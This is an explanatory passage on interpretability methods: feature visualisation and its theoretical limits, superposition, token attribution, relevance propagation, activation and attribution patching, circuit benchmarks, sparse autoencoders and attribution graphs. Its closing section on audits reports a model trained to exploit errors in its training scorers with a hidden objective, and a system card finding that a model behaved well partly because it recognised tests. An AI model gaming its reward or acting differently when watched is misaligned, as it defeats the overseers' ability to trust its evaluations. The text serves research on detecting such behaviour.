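A synthesised image may activate the "cat" node without showing what the network uses to recognise cats. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a test. If the image does show what the network uses, it should activate much the same nodes in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

They tested GoogLeNet's class nodes because, unlike hidden nodes, these have a known meaning. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images. They did this for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with a synthesised image of its class. If the average correlations are *s*<sub>same</sub>, *s*<sub>different</sub> and *s*<sub>synth</sub>, the normalised similarity is

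(*s*<sub>synth</sub> − *s*<sub>different</sub>)/(*s*<sub>same</sub> − *s*<sub>different</sub>).

The similarity is 1 if the synthesised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between photographs of the same class, 0.2 between photographs of different classes, and 0.26 between the synthesised image and photographs of its class, the similarity is (0.26 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2) = 0.2.

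The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Other measures of correlation gave the same result. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a useful image of a cat does not need the fine texture of a photograph. But the middle layers supposedly respond to parts of objects, and in those layers an image made for "cat" was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizza were.

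Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images do not explain how the network processes photographs. This seems slightly too strong. The correlation covers every node in a layer, including those that respond to backgrounds. Photographs of airplanes often resemble each other because they share a blue sky, which a synthesised airplane may lack. Counting only the nodes that influence the class score would make the comparison fairer. Still, the result removes a reason for trusting the images, because an image can evidently activate a node strongly without activating the earlier layers as a photograph would.

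Passing the check would not prove that an image is reliable either. Görgün and colleagues' VITAL method, which matches a synthesised image's activations to those of photographs, would probably do well because it optimises something close to what the check measures.

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthesised images show unrelated things, with little change in accuracy. In one case, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. They therefore advise against using these images to audit a network that somebody else trained. They recommend using synthesised images to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and always together with other evidence such as photographs.

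### What a maximum cannot tell us

A function's highest and lowest points do little to determine the values in between, and better synthesis would not remove this basic difficulty. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for an idealised visualisation that finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activation and reports both values. The inputs are images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the user may apply any rule to predict the activation *f*(*x*) for another image *x*.

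A simple rule is to always guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest values, *f*<sub>min</sub> and *f*<sub>max</sub>. Its error never exceeds (*f*<sub>max</sub> − *f*<sub>min</sub>)/2, and by the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every rule and every function, there is another function with the same visualisation for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range. This holds even if the user knows that the function is a neural network trained in the usual way, or that it never falls as its inputs rise.

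For example, two nodes with a single input *x* can both have an activation of 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1. The first node's activation rises quickly to 0.9 at *x* = 0.1 and then slowly to 1, while the second's rises slowly to 0.1 at *x* = 0.9 and then quickly to 1. Their visualisations are identical, but at *x* = 0.5 their activations are about 0.94 and 0.06. Any prediction from the visualisation alone must be wrong by at least 0.44 for one of them, and sharper bends bring this minimum error close to 0.5.

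A second theorem covers the easier task of predicting only whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For the same kinds of function, no rule can guarantee a correct prediction here either. A guarantee is possible if the function is known to change slowly enough, or if it is a straight-line function of a single input.

The inputs that give a node its lowest and highest values don't determine what it computes, even if the node is only a weighted sum of two inputs. If each input can range from 0 to 1, the sums 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* and 0.1*a* + 0.9*b* are both lowest at (0, 0) and highest at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) they give 0.9 and 0.1. If the norm of the input is fixed instead, as in Erhan and colleagues' method, the two sums are highest at different inputs.

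Like the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues about attribution, this one rules out guarantees, but visualisations can still provide useful evidence. Participants in Borowski's experiments predicted activations from extreme images, at least when the photographs they judged were also extreme. The theorem explains why that success may not extend to photographs with mid-range activations. Photographs with the highest activations have the same limitation as extreme images, so adding them helps less than adding photographs from the middle of the range.

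### Polysemantic nodes and superposition

All four tests can fail either because the label is wrong or because no single label would be right. The second happens with polysemantic nodes, such as the one that seemed to respond to cats, foxes and cars.

Superposition is one explanation for such nodes. A layer may represent more features than it has nodes by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across several nodes. This pattern is called a direction, because a layer's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point. In the following example, two nodes represent three features. A node in the next layer detects flowers by computing ReLU(0.6 × node 1 + 0.8 × node 2 − 0.8):

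| In the image | Node 1 | Node 2 | Flower detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Text | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog face and text | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Node 1 responds to dog faces and flowers, and node 2 to text and flowers, so both are polysemantic. The flower detector still works when the features appear one at a time, but it fails when a dog face and text appear together, because their combined activity looks like a very strong flower signal. If such images are rare, the network gains a third feature and makes only occasional mistakes.

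The example also shows how superposition complicates the tests. The images that activate node 1 most strongly would all show dog faces. But ablating node 1 would also stop the flower detector from working, which would confuse someone who had labelled the node "dog face".

Zimmermann and colleagues had thought that larger networks might be easier to interpret because more features could have their own node. They found no such improvement, though their experiment didn't measure superposition directly. A node can also have a mixed response without superposition, since the things it responds to may share a shape.

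If features correspond to directions, it makes sense to look for the directions instead of labelling nodes one by one. For this reason, many researchers now use sparse autoencoders, whose features are learned directions.

### Why nodes are still useful

However, nodes are not just arbitrary directions. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by randomly rotating the activations of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all 256 channels. The next layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the network's accuracy need not change. But the number of different concepts that matched a coordinate fell by 80%. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the number would have stayed about the same.

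This shows that single channels are much better than random directions, but not that they are better than learned ones. Learned directions can be ambiguous too. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in sparse autoencoders. This is a reason not to assume that a learned feature has a single meaning, but it doesn't show that nodes are easier to interpret.

Nodes also have practical advantages over autoencoder features. The network itself computes a node's activation, whereas an autoencoder's features only approximately reconstruct the layer and depend on the autoencoder's training. Inspecting nodes requires no extra training. Recent methods such as *NeuronEye* (2026) still work with individual nodes.

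It is therefore reasonable to start with nodes and turn to learned directions when a node's moderate activations don't fit its label or ablating it has unexpected effects. A learned direction needs the same four tests, because its label also usually comes from its strongest examples.

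## Applying both methods to language models

Sparse autoencoders come mainly from research on language models, where gradient attribution and node inspection are also common. A language model takes a text and scores each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so predicting the next token is like classifying an image, but with tens of thousands of classes or more.

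Most language models are transformers, so they use attention, as vision transformers do. After each attention step, a small fully connected network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to a running total called the residual stream, whose value after the last layer determines the scores.

### From pixels to words

A word can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, so a score has no gradient with respect to words. The model first replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and the score does have a gradient with respect to these numbers. But a small change to an embedding usually gives a list that doesn't correspond to any word, so the gradient describes inputs that the model never receives in use.

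The gradient contains one rate for each number in the embedding, often thousands per token, and a readable map needs one number per token. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, 1 and 2, with gradients of 3 and −1:

| Way of reducing the list | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | √(3² + 1²) | 3.2 |
| Sum of gradient times input | 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 | 1 |
| Length of gradient times input | √(3² + 2²) | 3.6 |

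The length of the gradient measures sensitivity. The sum estimates the token's contribution compared with an embedding of zeros. Its sign shows whether the token raised the score, but large positive and negative parts can cancel. The last option prevents this cancellation but loses the sign. Papers use the name "gradient times input" for both the sum and the last option, so an author has to state which one a map uses.

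The choice of which output to explain matters more for language models than for image models because there are so many possible next tokens. After "The secretaries near the cars", one could explain the score of "have" minus the score of "has", rather than the score of "have" alone. Many words in a sentence make a verb likely without affecting whether it is singular or plural. The subtraction removes most of what the two verbs share, so the map shows what made the verb plural.

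Sometimes no single token is the right target. A translation can often continue in several ways, and the words that favour one phrasing may differ from those that favour another. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, therefore offer three targets. All three measure a token's influence by the length of a gradient and need only one backward pass:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the score of one chosen token.
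- **Temperature Scope** uses the model's confidence. The scores are weighted sums of the numbers in the final layer, so doubling all those numbers doubles every score. Two scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, while 4 and 2 give 0.88 and 0.12. The target is the overall size of the final numbers.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the probabilities as a whole. It finds the direction in which a small change to the final numbers would alter the probabilities most, then measures how far each token can move them in that direction.

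In one example, Semantic Scope traced LLaMA-3.2's prediction that a person was "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". This suggests a political stereotype, which one could test by replacing "Columbia" with another university's name.

Liu and colleagues tested the methods by replacing the embeddings of the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They tested each of six models on 1,000 story passages and 1,000 German–English translations. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the best Scope significantly outperformed the better of integrated gradients and gradient times input.

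Some of the gains are small. On stories with the smallest LLaMA model, the average fall was 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input and 0.26 for random deletion. The comparison also slightly favours the Scopes, because it sets the best of three Scopes against the best of two older methods, with both chosen from the same results. The more surprising result is that Temperature and Fisher Scope did so well without information about which token was correct.

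The one clear loss was on translations with Gemma-3 4B, where integrated gradients scored 1.34 and Fisher Scope 1.20. When Liu and colleagues replaced the deleted tokens with a padding token instead of zeros, the order reversed, with 0.42 for integrated gradients and 0.48 for Temperature Scope. As with images, the replacement value can determine which method performs better.

### Passing relevance through attention

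Attention causes a problem for layer-wise relevance propagation. An attention step multiplies each token's values by an attention weight and adds up the products, and both the values and the weights depend on the text. Earlier versions of the method held the attention weights fixed, as *HiLRP* does for vision transformers, so they couldn't explain those weights.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the product is 2. If that product's relevance is also 2, the weight and the value each get 1, whereas the earlier rule would give all of it to the value.

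The weight's share then has to pass through the softmax that produced the weight. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is a softmax input, *s<sub>i</sub>* the corresponding output and *R<sub>i</sub>* the relevance arriving there, the input receives

*x<sub>i</sub>*(*R<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>* Σ<sub>j</sub> *R<sub>j</sub>*).

For inputs of 2 and 0, the softmax weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1, the first input receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, and the rest goes to a constant term. If the first input is 6 instead of 2, it receives only about 0.015. The rule is gradient times input applied to the softmax, so it still assigns little relevance to the inputs of a saturated attention step.

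Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting tokens in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and taking the area between the two curves. They did this for LLaMA 2-7b on film reviews and on Wikipedia text. They also checked how often the top-ranked token lay inside the marked answer when another model, Mixtral 8x7b, answered questions about a passage:

| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia | Top token in answer |
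|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 47% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| Relevance propagation, attention weights fixed | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

AttnLRP came first on all three. The last column measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since the model may have used words outside the marked answer, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge.

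In the deletion tests on film reviews and Wikipedia text, gradient times input was barely better than random. In Liu and colleagues' deletion experiments, it was nearly as good as the Scopes and usually at least as good as integrated gradients. The results may differ because the models and measures were different, and also because of how the products were reduced to one number. Liu and colleagues used the length of the products, in which positive and negative parts can't cancel. They did not test AttnLRP, so neither set of results shows whether AttnLRP is better than the Scopes.

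### Estimating what happens when an activation changes

Token attributions treat the model as a single function from text to score. To find out which internal parts matter, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". They then rerun the first prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the second, and record how the prediction "Spain" changes. This is similar to ablation but more precise, because the activation is replaced with a value the model produces rather than with zero.

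Each replacement takes a forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that the large language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion MLP node activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, far too many to test individually.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient at the old activation.

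The formula resembles gradient times input, but it uses an internal activation in place of a pixel and the second prompt as the baseline. It assumes that the gradient stays constant as the activation changes. For example, if the output is the square of an activation *a*, and *a* goes from 2 to 0.5, the gradient at 2 is 2*a* = 4, so the estimated change is −1.5 × 4 = −6. The true change is 0.25 − 4 = −3.75. The estimate overstates the decrease because the gradient falls from 4 to 1 as *a* falls.

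Integrated gradients can correct this error by averaging the slope between the two activations. The exact average is 2.5, which gives −1.5 × 2.5 = −3.75. With five steps, at activations of 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2, the average slope is 2.8 and the estimate is −4.2.

### Repairing the estimate

Estimates that are too large do little harm, because researchers can check the highest-ranked parts by direct replacement. An estimate near zero for an important part is a bigger problem, because nobody will check that part. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such underestimates and corrected both in a method they call AtP*.

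One cause is saturated attention. With two tokens to choose from, a score difference of 6 gives the first an attention weight of 0.9975, and the slope of the weight at that point is about 0.0025. If a replacement lowers the difference to 0, the gradient predicts that the weight falls by 0.015, but it falls by almost 0.5. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. Doing this for all such replacements takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

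The other cause is cancellation between an activation's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. A 10% error that makes the indirect effect −9.9 reduces the estimated total to 0.1. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that carries some of the indirect effect disturbs the cancellation, so the activation no longer looks unimportant.

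Kramár and colleagues compared the methods by how many forward passes they needed to find and confirm the parts with the largest true effects. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, ordinary attribution patching beat the alternatives that replace activations in groups, and AtP* did better than both. Because AtP* can still miss parts, they also replaced random groups of the remaining activations to put an upper limit, at a stated level of confidence, on the largest missed effect.

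RelP (relevance patching) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the results of direct replacement was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

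RelP's coefficients are not exact either. For a product, the method halves the gradient so that relevance doesn't double. Treating *a*² as the product *a* × *a* gives a coefficient of 2 at *a* = 2, instead of the gradient's 4. The estimated effect of changing *a* to 0.5 is then −3, which is closer to the true effect of −3.75 than the gradient's estimate of −6, but too small. In this example, RelP is exact only for a replacement value of 0. Its high correlations are therefore an experimental result about particular models and tasks, and it is still worth checking the top-ranked parts directly.

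### A benchmark for finding circuits

Researchers often want a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that is enough for a task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, test how well different methods find one. For each method, they keep the top-ranked connections and give all others their values from a second prompt. They then compare the model's preference for the right answer with that of the full model. Repeating this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, gives an average distance, where 0 is best:

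| Method for ranking connections | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Direct replacement | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients along inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients along activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

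The "names" task uses sentences like the one about Mary and John. Integrated gradients along inputs had the best average over all tasks and over two measures, but plain attribution patching did better on the hard science questions.

Direct replacement did badly with Qwen-2.5, although it measures the effects that the other methods estimate. Mueller and colleagues could only run it on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may explain part of the result. A more fundamental reason is that a circuit test changes many connections at once, while direct replacement changes one at a time and, like the ablation of single nodes, can miss connections that duplicate each other. A method's estimates can therefore closely match the results of direct replacement and still lead to a poor circuit.

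In a later competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and removing parts with unstable contributions worked particularly well, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains a system to produce the rankings, extends the benchmark to single MLP nodes and autoencoder features. Its rankings differ from those of older methods mainly in where they place the MLPs.

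### Top sentences instead of top images

A ranking shows which nodes matter but not what they respond to, so Achtibat and colleagues built displays much like the precomputed panes of DeepVis. They ran Phi-1.5, a small language model, on summaries of Wikipedia articles and collected the sentences that activated each MLP node most. They then used AttnLRP to mark the tokens responsible, as DeepVis uses deconvolution to mark the responsible parts of its top images.

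A display for a text model can also show which tokens an MLP node makes more likely, which DeepVis doesn't do. An active node adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. Multiplying this list by the weights that produce the final scores gives those tokens, at least if later layers don't change the node's effect. Synthesising inputs is harder for text than for images, though, because following the gradient leads to embeddings that match no words.

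For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic". Node 3948 in layer 17 was among the most relevant nodes. Its top sentences were about cold weather, and it made "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing" more likely. Achtibat and colleagues switched this node off and strongly amplified another that responded to sweets. The model then generated text in which ice bears lived in a candy store.

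This shows that changing the two nodes together can change the answer, but not how much the model relied on node 3948, because amplifying the other node might have been enough on its own. A better test would be to switch off only node 3948 and compare the effect with that of switching off other, equally active nodes.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Most displays of this kind now show sparse autoencoder features instead of nodes. The autoencoder's encoder computes many weighted sums of the activations at one place in the model, usually far more sums than there are activations. A rule such as ReLU sets most of these sums to zero, and the rest are the feature activations. A decoder multiplies each feature activation by that feature's direction and adds the results to reconstruct the original activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and, in a common version, penalises the total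 of the feature activations.

In the earlier example of superposition, two nodes represented a dog face as (1, 0), text as (0, 1) and a flower as (0.6, 0.8). An autoencoder could reconstruct the flower pattern as 0.6 of "dog face" plus 0.8 of "text", a total of 1.4. Using 1 of "flower" gives the same pattern with a total of 1, so the penalty favours the right answer.

The penalty can also favour a wrong reconstruction. A picture with both a dog face and text gives (1, 1), and the correct reconstruction has a total of 2. But 1.25 of "flower" plus 0.25 of "dog face" also gives (1, 1), with a total of 1.5. The flower feature would then be active for a picture without a flower, as the flower detector was in the original example.

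Websites such as Neuronpedia give each feature its own page. A typical page shows the texts that activate the feature most, with the responsible tokens shaded. It also lists the tokens the feature makes more likely and gives a short description written by a language model. The top texts have the same weakness as DeepVis's top nine images, since they show only the strongest responses.

It is not clear that features are better units than nodes. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M matches verbs to their subjects, and found that about 100 features accounted for most of its performance, whereas it took about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Arora and colleagues think such comparisons have used the wrong nodes. Earlier work measured the output of each MLP, where the activations have already been mixed. Arora and colleagues measured the activations just after the nonlinear step,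 which acts on each node separately and so gives single nodes a special role.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP in place of integrated gradients, about 200 nodes reproduced the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly, and circuits made of nodes were then as small as circuits made of features. The main test covers four simple kinds of sentence, so the result may not hold for harder tasks.

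Mueller and colleagues also found no advantage in using autoencoder features over the model's own activations. They looked for the parts of a model that store a given quantity, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They then replaced the values of those parts with values from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. For the position of the answer in Gemma-2, predictions were right 63% of the time on average when they selected from the model's own activations, and 54% when they selected from autoencoder features.

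### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, combine features with gradients to trace a single prediction. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features reproduce what the MLPs compute instead of reconstructing a set of activations. They then replace the MLPs with these features and hold the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors constant at their values for the prompt.

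Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, so the gradient of a later feature's sum with respect to an earlier feature's activation is a fixed weight that saturation cannot distort. Multiplying this weight by the earlier activation gives the strength of the connection. For example, if a feature for "Dallas" has an activation of 2 and its weight to a feature for "Texas" is 1.5, it contributes 3 to the sum for "Texas". The researchers then remove weak connections, group similar features and draw the result as a graph.

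In Anthropic's best-known example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", as if the model had worked out the state first. The researchers checked this by changing the "Texas" features and observing the effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues found similar results in the MLP nodes of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They found small sets of nodes for steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing these nodes changed the answer. The path is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the transcoder.

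The graphs leave several things out. Because the attention weights are constant, a graph can show what information moved from "Dallas" to a later word but not why the model attended to "Dallas". The features also reproduce the MLPs imperfectly, so the graph includes the difference as error nodes, which contribute to the result but have no description.

Such errors can matter a great deal. In experiments with sparse autoencoders, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the error terms for the residual stream, and the model's performance collapsed. Removing those for attention and the MLPs did less harm. A graph with large error nodes may be missing an important part of the computation, so a reader should check how much of the output they account for. Each graph also describes only one prompt, and the model may use a different path to answer another question about Texas.

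### Use in audits

Developers have begun to use features when they examine models for unwanted behaviour. In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three discovered the hidden objective. The researchers could check the teams' answers because they had planted the objective. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoder features, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data, so their success doesn't show that inspecting features alone would have been enough.

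An audit of a model before release has no known answer to check against. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic describes features related to fake or suspicious scenarios that became more active during training. This suggested that the model behaved well in some tests partly because it recognised them as tests. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. This is stronger evidence than the features' descriptions alone because it shows an effect on behaviour. Suppressing features can also disturb a model in other ways, so to support this explanation, the effect has to be larger than that of suppressing unrelated features.
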